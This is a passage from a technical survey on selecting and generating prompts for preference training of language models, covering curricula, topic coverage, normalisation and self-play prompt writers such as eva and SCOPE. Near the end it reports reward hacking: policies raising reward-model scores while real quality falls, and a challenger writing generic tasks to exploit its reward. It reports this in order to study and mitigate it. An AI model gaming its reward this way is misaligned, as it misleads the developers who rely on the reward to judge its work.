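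If the starting value $c_0$ is 0.1, the pool contains 51% of the pairs after a quarter of training and 71% halfway through. A hard pair enters late, when the draws are spread over nearly all the other pairs as well. Over the whole run, a pair with rank $d$ is drawn about $2(1-d)$ times as often as the average pair. In five epochs, the easiest pairs get about nine draws each and those in the middle get five, but the hardest tenth average only half a draw each, so many of them are never drawn.

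Kumar and colleagues combine the growing pool with Curri-DPO's stages in a method called Staged-Competence. They measure difficulty by having the untrained policy answer each prompt and comparing its answer $\hat y$ with the safe response $y^+$ and the unsafe response $y^-$:

$$m = \cos(e_{\hat y}, e_{y^+}) - \cos(e_{\hat y}, e_{y^-})$$

Here $e$ is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a response, and the cosine measures how similar two responses are. If the policy's answer has a similarity of 0.8 to the safe response and 0.5 to the unsafe one, $m$ is 0.3 and the pair counts as easy. Swapping the two similarities gives an $m$ of −0.3, and the pair counts as hard. Training goes through three equal groups of pairs, from high to low $m$. The pool of pairs grows during training on each group, and a new reference model replaces the old one after each group.

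Across three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters and three runs of each, Staged-Competence lowered the rate of harmful responses on unfamiliar safety tests by 13.6 percentage points compared with standard DPO. It also lowered the success rate of attempts to trick the policy into harmful answers by 16.5 points. Staged-Competence matched standard DPO's safety with 75% of the data. The number of training steps was the same for two models and slightly lower for the third.

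Postponing wrong labels is a less likely explanation here than in other studies, because Kumar and colleagues cleaned the data first. GPT-4o-mini judged 82% of the chosen responses in one source dataset unsafe, and 87% of the rejected responses in the other safe. The researchers kept only pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one.

But the method still changes the order, the number of draws and the reference model together. Kumar and colleagues compare it with four other methods, including shuffled DPO with a fixed reference and Curri-DPO, but none of them updates the reference model while training on randomly chosen thirds of the data. A run that did so would show how much of the gain comes from the updates. The gap between the policy's log-probabilities for safe and unsafe responses jumped at the start of each new stage, when both the reference model and the group of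 pairs changed.

### Adapting the order without forgetting

A fixed order relies on difficulty scores from before training, which go out of date as the model improves. In Lin and colleagues' version with internal scoring, the reward model instead rescores the remaining pairs before each stage and takes the quarter with the largest gaps. With 60,000 pairs, four stages require 135,000 scorings in total, and 100 stages would require about three million. On their mixed set of pairs, this rule performed about as well as their fixed stages, which need no scoring.

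A weakness of internal scoring is that it measures the size of the reward gap without checking the label, so a pair counts as easy even if the reward model gives the rejected response a reward 3 higher than the chosen one. Starting with easy pairs therefore means training early on some of the model's most confident disagreements with the labels. This could correct the model's mistakes quickly, but if the labels are wrong, the model learns their errors before it reaches more trustworthy pairs.

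When stages are separate, training on hard material could also erase what the model learned from easy material. A growing pool reduces this risk by keeping easy examples in use, and ByteDance's schedule reduces it by ending with the full mixture. Curri-DPO doesn't reuse old pairs, but it repeats every prompt with a harder pair.

In Mordig and colleagues' experiments, forgetting was not a problem. Their easy-to-hard schedule used one difficulty level at a time, so Llama 3.2 1B finished training on five-step problems. It still solved 98% of one-step problems, the same share as after random sampling. But these problems all followed the same rules, so practice on long ones also exercised the skills needed for short ones. A policy that learns to refuse dangerous requests in one stage and to write poems in the next may not practice refusing during the second stage.

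## How should topics and tasks be covered?

The policy is trained only on the kinds of prompts in the pool, whatever order the developer chooses. If the pool contains no legal questions, scoring prompts by difficulty or arranging them in a curriculum will not add any. Coverage is how fully the labelled prompts represent the topics, tasks and risks that arise when the model is used. It depends first on who writes the prompts, and then on how the developer corrects the mixture.

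### Customers, annotators and volunteers

Early developers of RLHF had few realistic prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected the prompts for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Customers rarely sent instructions to GPT-3, so OpenAI first asked its labellers to write some, partly based on the uses customers had listed when applying for access. It then gathered prompts from people who used early InstructGPT models on a test website. Customers supplied 80% of the 33,207 prompts for training the reward model and all 31,144 for reinforcement learning.

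Requests for a new piece of text, such as a story, made up 45.6% of the reward model's prompts. Another 12.4% were open questions, 11.2% were requests for ideas, and only 1.9% were requests to extract information from a text. About 96% of the whole dataset was in English.

Anthropic had crowdworkers write prompts while chatting with its models (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In some conversations the workers asked for help, and in others they tried to provoke harmful responses. The first round produced 44,000 comparisons on helpfulness and 42,000 on harm. Later rounds added 74,000 on helpfulness but only 2,000 on harm, so harm's share of all comparisons fell from 49% to 27%. When Anthropic was deciding which workers to keep, about 20 people accounted for roughly 80% of the data, so the topics depended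 heavily on what those people thought to ask. Anthropic also discouraged repetition, which Bai and colleagues suspect pushed experienced workers towards more obscure subjects.

Meta's annotators also wrote the prompts for Llama 2, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers collect such data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta made the prompts for Llama 3 more complex after each round to target areas where the model lagged. For Llama 4, the survey found only a vague statement that classifiers helped select high-quality prompts. Prompts can also come from volunteers, more than 13,000 of whom contributed to *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), a public dataset with over 10,000 branching conversations.

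### Logged chats and public collections

Academic researchers had no customers whose prompts they could collect, so Zhao, Ren and colleagues offered people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish their conversations. *WildChat* (2024) describes the resulting million conversations and reports that the prompts are more diverse and cover more languages than those in comparable datasets. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) counts 478,498 English transcripts among WildChat's 1,039,785. A developer who keeps only English prompts, as Yu and colleagues did for RIP, loses over half of the conversations before applying any selection rule.

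Logs also reflect who happened to find the service. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for mapping chat logs, shows that WildChat has a cluster of prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and that another collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, has a cluster about chemistry. The 70,000 image requests that Yu and colleagues removed made up about a quarter of their English prompts.

A few heavy users can have a similar effect. While cleaning a later release with 4.8 million conversations, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) removed 3,099 internet addresses in one step. They accounted for 677,000 conversations, about 218 each, while the addresses in the final set averaged 1.4 conversations.

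Many developers reuse public collections, so they inherit their gaps. HelpSteer2-Preference, a human-labelled dataset from NVIDIA, excluded coding and non-English prompts. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) filled these gaps with prompts from ShareGPT. UltraFeedback combines several instruction datasets, and newer recipes use it as one of many sources.

### What is in a recent open recipe?

*Olmo 3* gives unusually full figures. It lists the sources of 259,922 DPO prompts for the Instruct model, which answers directly, and 200,000 for the Think model, which reasons at length first. Adding up the sources gives these shares:

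| Kind of prompt | Instruct (%) | Think (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat and precise instructions | 27.9 | 32.7 |
| Coding | 16.0 | 11.7 |
| Science | 13.5 | 10.6 |
| Mathematics | 10.4 | 9.7 |
| Safety | 10.3 | 5.9 |
| UltraFeedback and DaringAnteater | 8.9 | 16.9 |
| Older language tasks and tables | 6.7 | 10.4 |
| Synthetic multi-turn chats | 3.8 | none |
| Multilingual | 2.5 | 2.0 |

Real conversations from WildChat make up only 12% of the Instruct prompts and 20% of the Think prompts, so neither pool matches ordinary use. The mixture also changes between stages of training, with safety prompts rising from 5% of the Instruct model's supervised fine-tuning data to 10% of its DPO data.

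To choose the fine-tuning mixture, the developers started with 100,000 examples and added as many as 100,000 more from one category at a time. The table shows some results for the Instruct recipe, which they tested on an older model.

| Category added | Average of eight benchmarks | Coding (HumanEval) | AlpacaEval | Precise instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 23.2 | 5.8 | 61.7 |
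| WildChat | 30.9 | 23.2 | 19.2 | 59.7 |
| Precise instructions | 30.7 | 14.6 | 5.5 | 74.1 |
| Code | 28.7 | 26.8 | 5.8 | 57.3 |
| Safety | 27.0 | 14.0 | 6.8 | 56.0 |

Most categories of data improved the skill they matched but made some others worse. Safety data lowered the average score across the eight benchmarks the most, but none of them measures safety. A developer who set each category's share by this average would have removed the safety prompts, so the choice of benchmarks partly determines the mixture. These experiments trained on example answers, and preference labels may have different effects.

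Filtering by quality can also distort the mix of tasks. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) combined the best pairs from several public preference datasets, then relaxed the quality requirement to bring back more information-seeking and reasoning prompts. The extra pairs still needed a reward above the 70th percentile. This increased the number of information-seeking prompts by 5% in one version and 10% in another.

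### Tools for changing the mixture

A developer can tag each prompt by topic, count the tags, and add or remove prompts accordingly. The Olmo developers sorted prompts using OpenAI's taxonomy of ChatGPT queries. They then cut back excessive greetings and topics irrelevant to a text model, such as requests for images. They report, based on manual checks, that this improved the model's behaviour. The annotation prompts in *Skywork-Reward-V2* also record how objective and how controversial each task is. These labels could reveal that a pool consists almost entirely of questions with agreed answers.

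Clustering can find categories that nobody thought to tag. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings lie close together, and an algorithm groups nearby prompts. The developer can then sample from every group so that the largest ones don't dominate. But the groups may reflect language or format rather than topic, and the developer usually has to decide how fine they should be.

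Deduplication removes repeated requests. For InstructGPT, OpenAI looked for prompts that shared a long opening. This would catch many of WildChat's Midjourney requests, which start with the same instructions, but it would not match "How do I get red wine out of a wool rug?" with "Spilled merlot on my woollen carpet, help!" For *RMGAP*, a benchmark for reward models, Zhou and Li (2026) also removed prompts whose embeddings were very similar. But a loose similarity threshold can remove too much. "Can I take ibuprofen with paracetamol?" and "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" look alike but need opposite answers.

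OpenAI also limited each user to 200 prompts, so one customer could supply at most 0.8% of the customer prompts used to train the reward model. The same limit would have little effect on the later WildChat release, because 3,099 addresses with 200 conversations each could still contribute about 620,000 conversations. A limit of ten would cut this to about 31,000.

Quotas set a minimum or maximum for each topic. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which describes an open 35-billion-parameter model, sets minimum coverage and limits how much of the training text any one category can provide. It uses difficulty to prioritise examples only after applying these quotas, because a mixture of only hard tasks might over-represent one type of environment. The rules cover demonstrations and reinforcement-learning tasks, but a developer could use the same order for preference labels, setting quotas first and then ranking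 prompts within them.

### How a single ranking can empty a topic

The order matters because rewards may not be comparable between topics. Suppose a developer can label only four of eight prompts and wants those with the highest mean reward. Four prompts ask for recipes and four for poems. If the reward model scores every poem lower than every recipe, the developer will label only the recipe prompts.

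| Topic | Mean rewards | Standardised within the topic |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 3.0, 2.6, 2.4, 2.0 | 1.39, 0.28, −0.28, −1.39 |
| Poems | 1.4, 1.1, 0.9, 0.6 | 1.37, 0.34, −0.34, −1.37 |

The four highest rewards all belong to recipes, so the developer would buy no labels on poems. If the developer kept the lowest rewards instead, they would label only poems.

Shen and colleagues avoid this problem in Pre-PPO by normalising scores within each domain before selecting prompts. A common way to do this is to standardise the scores, as GRPO does within a group of responses:

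$$z(x) = \frac{r(x) - \mu_d}{s_d}$$

Here $r(x)$ is the prompt's mean reward, and $\mu_d$ and $s_d$ are the average and standard deviation of the mean rewards in its domain $d$. The recipes have an average of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.36, and the poems have an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.29. Two recipes and two poems now have the four highest standardised scores, and two of each have the four lowest.

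Standardising does not guarantee each topic an equal share. If one poem prompt scored 5.0 and the other three 1.0, the top four would include three recipes and one poem. Taking the best half of each topic would still give two poems and two recipes. Selecting within each topic also works for measures of spread. If RIP had used each topic's median gap as the cutoff, its gap test would have kept half of the coding prompts.

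Normalisation also hides real differences between topics. If the policy writes worse poems than recipes, standardised scores will not show it, and the developer needs people to compare the two. A topic full of broken prompts still keeps its share of the selected prompts. The result also depends on how the developer defines topics. If the reward model scores Swahili poems lower than English ones, a ranking within "poems" could still remove all the Swahili prompts.

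Normalisation also doesn't make the ranking equally reliable in every topic. The best reward model in Zhou and Li's tests picked the response whose style suited the request in 73.1% of chat pairs but only 65.9% of reasoning pairs.

### Does more variety produce a better policy?

Selecting prompts for variety did poorly in the most direct test. In their comparison with RIP, Yu and colleagues used InsTag's tags to build a more varied set from the 20,000 WildChat prompts. They dropped prompts whose tags were already represented, which left 9,952. The table compares DPO on this set with DPO on all 20,000.

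| Benchmark | All prompts | Filtered for variety |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | 48.4 | 40.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2, plain (%) | 45.9 | 41.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 37.9 | 40.4 |
| WildBench | 41.5 | 43.4 |

The 8.3-point drop on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 is too large to dismiss as noise, but the gains on the other benchmarks are small enough that they might be noise. The smaller training set is unlikely to explain the drop, because models trained with three other filters that kept about 10,000 prompts scored between 46.3% and 49.0%.

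The filter may explain this result. Once a few prompts have covered a common tag, it drops later prompts with only that tag, however many users ask for the same kind of help. It keeps rare requests, including odd or broken ones. The result is evidence against flattening the distribution of tags in raw chat logs, but not against covering many topics. A developer could cover as many tags while keeping several prompts for each common one.

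For RLHF, Hou and colleagues recommend collecting as many diverse prompts as possible for the reward model, but a moderate number of high-quality prompts for the policy. Their own data for both models was about 40% chat, 30% mathematics and 30% code.

The experiment behind the first recommendation used up to 11,000 mathematics questions and tested whether the reward model could pick correct solutions. Adding questions helped more than adding solutions to each question, which supports using many different problems. However, the experiment did not test whether covering a wider range of topics helps, and its labels recorded whether a solution was correct rather than which one people preferred.

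Hou and colleagues trained the policy on more than 200,000 prompts. Scores on most reasoning benchmarks rose quickly and then levelled off, although the reward kept increasing. This supports using a moderate number of prompts, but they did not compare high-quality prompts with ordinary ones. Shen and colleagues added five million unfiltered prompts to the policy's pool and saw no improvement, which also fits this advice.

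There is also a good reason to train the reward model and the policy on different pools of prompts. The reward model has to score whatever the policy writes, so gaps in its training data can produce false rewards. The policy's prompts can then be selected from the topics where those rewards are reliable. With DPO, one set of labelled prompts has to serve both purposes.

### Real use, equal shares or the cost of mistakes?

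A pool that mirrors real use gives the model the most practice on what users ask most often. Ouyang and colleagues compared their supervised baseline with versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN and a similar collection, T0, using prompts from customers whose data was not in the training set. The FLAN version won only 29.8% of comparisons against the baseline, and the T0 version won 26.8%. This suggests that a pool of standard language tasks prepares a model poorly for real requests. But the collections also contain different kinds of answers, so the prompts may not explain the whole difference.

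A log only records what one service's users ask, though, and people may stop asking for things a model does badly. Giving each topic an equal share of the labels avoids this but depends on an arbitrary list of topics. If a developer splits "coding" into Python and JavaScript, coding gets twice as many labels.

A developer can instead give more labels to topics where mistakes are costly. Suppose labels on one topic teach nothing about another, and each topic's squared error shrinks in proportion to the number of labels $n_i$. If topic $i$ has a share $p_i$ of real use and an error on it costs $c_i$, the expected cost is proportional to $\sum_i p_i c_i / n_i$. For a fixed number of labels, this is smallest when

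$$n_i \propto \sqrt{p_i c_i}$$

In the earlier example of a pool with 1% medical prompts, 1,000 labels would be divided as follows:

| Cost of a medical error compared with others | Other labels | Medical labels |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 909 | 91 |
| 25 times as high | 666 | 334 |
| 100 times as high | 499 | 501 |

Matching the mix of topics in real use would provide only ten medical labels, which is too few in all three cases. An equal split is right only if medical errors are about 100 times as serious as other errors. The developer has to estimate how serious each kind of error is, and people will disagree about the estimates.

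A model trained on labels for one topic also learns something about others, which makes the exact shares less important. InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes follow instructions in other languages, although both were rare in its training data. But this transfer fails when topics require different judgements. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Larger reward models trained on both kinds of data were more accurate on each and less sensitive to the proportions. For a large model, having some labels for every important kind of judgement may therefore matter more than getting the shares exactly right.

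## Can new prompts be written where the model is weak?

A pool can cover a topic and still have too few prompts where the policy is weak. If it has only three questions about stains on wool and the policy answers all of them badly, the developer soon runs out of useful material. The developer can then write more prompts like those three or search other collections for them. Several methods automate this. The reported gains from eva, the best known, are large, but they are smaller when compared with training on the same number of new human prompts.

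### Regret as a measure of weakness

Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, describe training as a game between a creator, which supplies prompts, and a solver, which is the policy. The creator looks for prompts with high regret, the average reward the policy loses by falling short of the best possible policy $\pi^*$:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]$$

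If the prompt creator's only objective were low reward, it could succeed by writing impossible prompts. Regret measures how far the model's reward falls short of the best policy's, so it is small on impossible prompts, where even the best policy earns little.

The best policy's reward is unknown, so eva uses the highest reward in a small sample of responses instead. For DPO and other methods that train on a fixed set of pairs, the estimate is the best reward minus the worst. For online reinforcement learning, it is the best reward minus the mean. If every sampled response fails, the estimate is low even when a better policy could answer the prompt. eva therefore favours prompts that the policy sometimes answers well over prompts it never answers well.

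The creator in eva is also a fixed procedure rather than a trained player. It estimates regret, samples prompts with high regret and has a language model rewrite them.

### One round with three prompts

Suppose the policy answers each of three prompts six times, the number Ye and colleagues use with DPO. The last two columns show the chance of selecting each prompt in a single draw.

| Prompt | Rewards | Best − worst | Best − mean | Chance, best − worst | Chance, best − mean |
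|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wine on a wool rug | 2.0, 1.8, 1.7, 1.5, 1.0, −0.2 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 73% | 58% |
| Capital of France | 2.1, 2.1, 2.0, 2.0, 1.9, 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 7% | 8% |
| Program to coordinate several databases | −0.6, −0.9, −1.0, −1.1, −1.2, −1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 20% | 33% |

The policy does worst on the database prompt, but eva is most likely to pick the rug prompt because one answer to that prompt was much worse than the others. If the best possible policy would earn 2.5 on every prompt, the true regrets would be 1.2, 0.5 and 3.5, and the database prompt would rank first.

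If eva draws the rug prompt, a language model rewrites it. Some rewrites make the prompt harder by adding a constraint, a specific detail or a step of reasoning, as in "How do I get red wine out of an antique wool rug without using vinegar?" Others move to a new subject, such as candle wax on a silk lampshade. The policy then trains on its best and worst answers to each new prompt.

In the DPO experiments, eva samples a quarter of the prompts and rewrites each one four times. The next training set is 80% rewritten prompts and 20% original ones. The method does not check that the rewritten prompts still have high regret before training on them.

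The online version updates its prompts at every training step and stores the new ones in a buffer of 3,200. It has three phases:

1. The policy trains on eight original prompts at a time. After each step, eva rewrites the four with the highest estimated regret, producing four new versions of each, and adds these to the buffer.
2. Once the buffer is full, half of each batch comes from the buffer, with a preference for high regret, and half from the original prompts. New rewrites replace the prompts already used for training and the oldest ones.
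3. When the original prompts run out, training continues on the buffer alone.

### How much of the gain comes from the new prompts?

Ye and colleagues started with gemma-2-9b-it, an instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter model from Google that scored 41.3% on Arena-Hard. DPO on 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, with rewards from ArmoRM, raised this to 51.6%, and a round of eva raised it to 60.1%.

The last 8.5 points include the effect of a second round of training. To separate that effect from the effect of the prompts themselves, the researchers also ran a second round on 10,000 new UltraFeedback prompts, which they describe as mostly human-written. They repeated the comparison with three other preference-training methods. The table shows Arena-Hard win rates.

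| Training method | After one round (%) | Second round with eva (%) | Second round with new human prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.6 | 60.1 | 59.8 |
| SPPO | 55.7 | 58.9 | 57.7 |
| SimPO | 52.3 | 60.7 | 54.6 |
| ORPO | 54.8 | 60.3 | 57.2 |

With DPO, eva's advantage over new human prompts is 0.3 points, far less than the standard error of about 2 points for a single score. With SimPO, it is 6.1 points, which is harder to attribute to noise. Overall, the rewritten prompts were at least as good as new human ones, which is useful when a developer has no more human prompts.

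Longer answers may explain part of the Arena-Hard gain with DPO. The average answer grew by 13% after the round of eva, but the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose only from 55.0% to 55.4%. With new human prompts, answers grew by 10% and the win rate rose to 55.7%.

The online results also depend on the amount of training. With RLOO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each response's reward with the average of the others, training on 10,000 human prompts gave an Arena-Hard score of 52.6%. With 10,000 prompts in total, eva reached 57.3%, a gain of 4.7 points, and with 30,000 in total, including rewritten ones, it reached 62.4%. Training on 60,000 human prompts gave 62.7%, so eva nearly matched that result with a sixth of the human prompts.

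When human prompts were plentiful, eva added less. After DPO on 60,000 human prompts, the policy scored 58.9%, and one round of eva brought it to 59.6%. The human-prompt baseline was also unstable. A second round on 20,000 new human prompts lowered the score from 53.2% to 47.0%, although 10,000 had raised it by eight points. Comparisons with a single run of such a baseline are therefore weak evidence of how good the generated prompts are.

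### Does it matter which prompts are rewritten?

To test the regret estimate, Ye and colleagues tried other ways of choosing which prompts to rewrite. All the runs started from the policy that scored 51.6% after DPO.

| Prompts favoured for rewriting | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|
| Large gap between best and worst reward | 60.1 |
| Large gap between best and mean reward | 60.0 |
| Large gap between best and second-best reward | 60.0 |
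| High mean reward | 58.5 |
| None (uniform draw) | 57.5 |
| Low mean reward | 56.7 |
| High reward variance | 54.8 |
| Small gap between best and worst reward | 52.3 |

Rewriting randomly chosen prompts gave 5.9 of the 8.5 points, and choosing them by reward gap added the other 2.6. Training on the high-regret prompts without rewriting them gave 55.3%, so selection alone did less than rewriting. Ye and colleagues list Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much stronger model, among the models for rewriting. If it wrote these prompts, some of the gain may come from using a stronger model.

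The poor result for variance is puzzling. The gap between the best and worst of six rewards is always between 2 and 3.5 times their standard deviation, so gap and variance should rank prompts similarly. Yet Ye and colleagues report only a weak correlation between the variance and their regret estimate. Sampling in proportion to variance concentrates on fewer prompts than sampling in proportion to the gap, because doubling every difference in reward doubles the gap but quadruples the variance. This and noise from single runs might each explain part of the 5.3-point difference.

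These results also conflict with RIP, which would drop many of the prompts that eva rewrites, because their reward gaps are large. One possible explanation is that rewriting repairs these prompts. A standard instruction in eva is to replace general terms with specific ones, which may clarify a vague prompt that had produced very different answers. This would fit Lee and colleagues' finding that rewriting helped, but nobody has compared the clarity of eva's prompts before and after rewriting.

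### Writing prompts like the good ones

Yu and colleagues also used RIP to write new prompts, in a method called Self-RIP. It takes the opposite approach from eva and starts with prompts on which even the policy's worst response is good:

1. RIP filters a pool of human prompts from WildChat.
2. The policy sees eight random examples from the filtered pool and writes a new prompt in the same style.
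3. A text-similarity check removes new prompts that are too close to existing ones, and a keyword filter removes those that mention images or graphs, which a text-only model usually cannot handle.
4. The policy answers the remaining prompts, and RIP filters them again with the same thresholds.

The baseline is Self-Instruct, which generates prompts the same way but takes its examples from the unfiltered pool. All the policies were trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO.

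| Method | Prompts used | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 20,000 | 49.1 | 38.5 | 40.0 |
| Filtered examples only | 20,000 | 53.6 | 43.7 | 44.8 |
| Filtered output only | 16,261 | 58.3 | 40.9 | 44.1 |
| Self-RIP, both filters | 18,812 | 60.2 | 42.1 | 42.5 |

Both filters helped on AlpacaEval 2, where Self-RIP scored 11.1 points higher than Self-Instruct. But when the examples were already filtered, also filtering the generated prompts lowered the Arena-Hard score by 1.6 points and the WildBench score by 2.3. Self-RIP beat filtered human prompts only on AlpacaEval 2, by 2.4 points. The 4,538 WildChat prompts that RIP kept gave 57.8% on that benchmark and higher scores than Self-RIP on the other two.

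Generated prompts also pass the filter much more often than human ones. RIP kept 23% of the WildChat prompts. Assuming the final filter started with 20,000 prompts in each case, it kept 81% of the Self-Instruct prompts and 94% of the Self-RIP prompts. The policy apparently writes prompts that it can already answer well, even when it sees unfiltered examples. Self-RIP therefore supplies more clean prompts but doesn't find the model's weaknesses.

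### Searching near known mistakes

A developer with a large collection of unlabelled or poorly labelled data may not need to write anything. *Skywork-Reward-V2* searches for pairs similar to those that its current reward model gets wrong. Its developers keep a set of human-verified pairs, and for each one they compute $p$, the probability that the reward model gives to the correct winner. They then retrieve $k$ similar pairs from the unverified pool:

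$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

A mistake with $p = 0.3$ adds eight new pairs, an uncertain success with $p = 0.6$ adds four, and a confident success with $p = 0.95$ adds one. Similarity depends on the conversation and a description of the task and what a good response needs, not on the two responses. Language models then label the new pairs, using similar human-verified pairs as examples, and the reward model trains on the labeled pairs. The developers repeated this cycle eight times.

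The search can only find weaknesses that appear in the verified set. If the set contains no questions about drug interactions, the search will miss mistakes about them. The reward model's weak points may also differ from the policy's, because a model can judge legal clauses well and still write them badly.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* does not show how much searching for the reward model's mistakes contributes. In one test, showing the labelling models similar human-verified examples raised the reward model's average score by 0.9 points, but the new pairs were a random sample, so the gain is not evidence for choosing pairs based on the reward model's mistakes. Human labelling brought a larger gain of 2.3 points over the starting model.

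### Training the prompt writer

Later methods train the creator, now usually called the challenger, instead of giving it fixed instructions. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), one model plays both roles, and the challenger gets a higher reward when the solver's reward is lower. eva does not use this goal because it rewards the challenger for writing impossible prompts. Safety teams use a similar set-up in which one model writes prompts that provoke harmful answers from another.

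Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, reward the challenger for tasks of medium difficulty. It reads a Wikipedia article and writes a task, such as a question that needs a long answer or a request for a plan. The solver has to find the relevant information by searching, without seeing the article. A frozen copy of the starting model writes a checklist from the article and scores the solver's answers by the share of items they meet. If the average score is $\bar g$, the difficulty part of the challenger's reward is

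$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - 2\,|\bar g - 0.5|\big)$$

This is 1 when the average score is 0.5, 0.4 when it is 0.2 or 0.8, and 0 when every answer meets all the items or every answer meets none. The solver then trains only on tasks with an average between 0.2 and 0.8. However, a task with an average of 0.5 is not useful if every answer meets the same half of the checklist, because the scores are then equal and the solver learns nothing from comparing them.

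After three rounds, the average score on eight open-ended benchmarks rose from 24.4 to 34.8 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 37.7 to 43.1 for Qwen3-8B, and from 30.7 to 38.5 for OLMo-3-7B. Training on about 9,000 curated prompts instead gave 33.4, 41.5 and 39.0, respectively. With the challenger frozen, progress stopped after the first round, so adapting the tasks to the solver seems to matter.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains the judge as well as the challenger, which writes tasks, and the solver, which answers them. A fixed judge limits progress because it gives no useful signal once the solver's answers differ in ways it cannot detect. The challenger earns more for tasks whose answers score low, but the solver trains only on the tasks whose scores have the largest standard deviation. If every answer to an impossible task scores badly, the task is unlikely to be used to train the solver,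 but the challenger still earns a high reward for writing it.

The judge learns from pairs of answers labelled according to how the model produced them. In one kind of pair, the solver's answer is assumed to be better than the challenger's. In the other, an answer assembled from smaller subtasks is assumed to be better than one written in a single attempt. These assumptions will sometimes be wrong, and the judge could also learn to recognise the solver's style instead of better answers.

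Chu and colleagues report that their method beats earlier ones by an average of 4.2 points on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 on open-ended ones. It kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the others declined after two. The judge starts as a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which had already trained on 26 million preference pairs, although they describe the method as using no data.

### How generated prompts go wrong

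A prompt writer can drift towards unanswerable or worthless prompts if its reward depends only on the solver. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) found that such a reward made the generated problems worse in long runs on formal proofs, and added a guide model to prevent this. For coding tasks, *Survive or Collapse* (2026) describes running each generated problem to obtain the correct output, then using a gate to decide whether the problem enters training. Programs can't check open-ended tasks this way, so methods for those tasks have to rely on a model's judgement. The challenger of Kwan and colleagues began to write generic tasks to exploit its reward when there were no checks that a task matched its source article and named things the solver could find.

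Errors in the reward model are harder to guard against, because they can make a prompt look useful. If six equally good responses are scored with independent errors of standard deviation 0.5, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is about 1.3. A method like eva would then rewrite the prompt and train on more prompts of the same kind. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed reward model can be given unfamiliar prompts, and recommend training it further as the prompts change. Their benchmark gains are somewhat reassuring, since the final answers were judged by GPT-4 and not by the reward model used in training.

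The danger grows with longer training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Guerreiro (2026) trained policies for clinical counselling and creative writing. The reward model's score kept rising, but results on external benchmarks eventually fell. Guerreiro's method, Dynalize, periodically has a language model read the policy's responses and write penalties for recurring flaws that the reward model seems to encourage. This allowed longer training and improved the final results. Dynalize does not choose prompts, but it could complement a prompt writer.

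Generated prompts can also move away from what users ask. In one example from Ye and colleagues, four rewrites turned a request for a transaction manager in C# into a request for a flowchart and Java code to manage cloud services. Over three rounds of eva, the average complexity of the prompts, as rated by a Gemini model, rose from 2.9 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, and the share of mathematics and coding grew. Harder prompts are useful if the policy needs them, but users rarely add three constraints to an everyday question and ask for step-by-step reasoning. Kwan and colleagues tested three models on WildBench, which uses real user queries, and all three scored lower when trained on generated tasks than on curated prompts, though only by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

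Repeated selection can also fill the training set with prompts on a few topics. Suppose 10% of the prompts are about coding, and their reward gaps are twice as large as those of other prompts. If rewriting never changes the topic, weighted sampling raises their share to 18% after one round, 31% after two and 47% after three. Taking a fifth of each new set from the original prompts lowers the share after three rounds to 34%. The increase slows if the policy gets better at coding and the gaps shrink, but not if the gaps come from errors in the reward model.

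The methods guard against these problems in different ways:

| Method | Unanswerable prompts | Reward-model errors | Drift from real use | Repeated themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eva | Favours prompts with at least one much better answer | No safeguard | Keeps some original prompts | Includes rewrites on new subjects |
| Self-RIP | Filters the new prompts | No safeguard | Uses examples from real chats | Removes close copies |
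| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Searches existing data | Retrains on newly labelled pairs | Searches more than 40 public sources | Retrieves at most eight pairs per mistake |
| SCOPE | Checks tasks against the source article | Penalises long answers | Bases tasks on Wikipedia, not user requests | Draws on many articles |
| J-Zero | Selects tasks with widely spread scores | Retrains the judge each round | No safeguard | Penalises similar tasks |

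Some of these safeguards are weak. Removing close copies does not stop a model from writing a thousand differently worded questions about Python, and Ye and colleagues note that rewriting one prompt at a time may limit variety. Original prompts protect against drift only until they run out, as they eventually do in the online version of eva. A developer could keep a fixed share of recent human prompts in every round and have people read a sample of the generated prompts.

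## Which prompts do these selection rules neglect?

A developer who looks for prompts where the policy is weak will collect few labels on what the policy already does well. Guo and colleagues give "Are you an AI assistant?" as an example of a prompt with low preference variance. Nearly every response is a version of "yes", so the responses get about the same reward and a label would barely change the policy. But the question also tests honesty, and a developer would want the answer to stay the same through later training.

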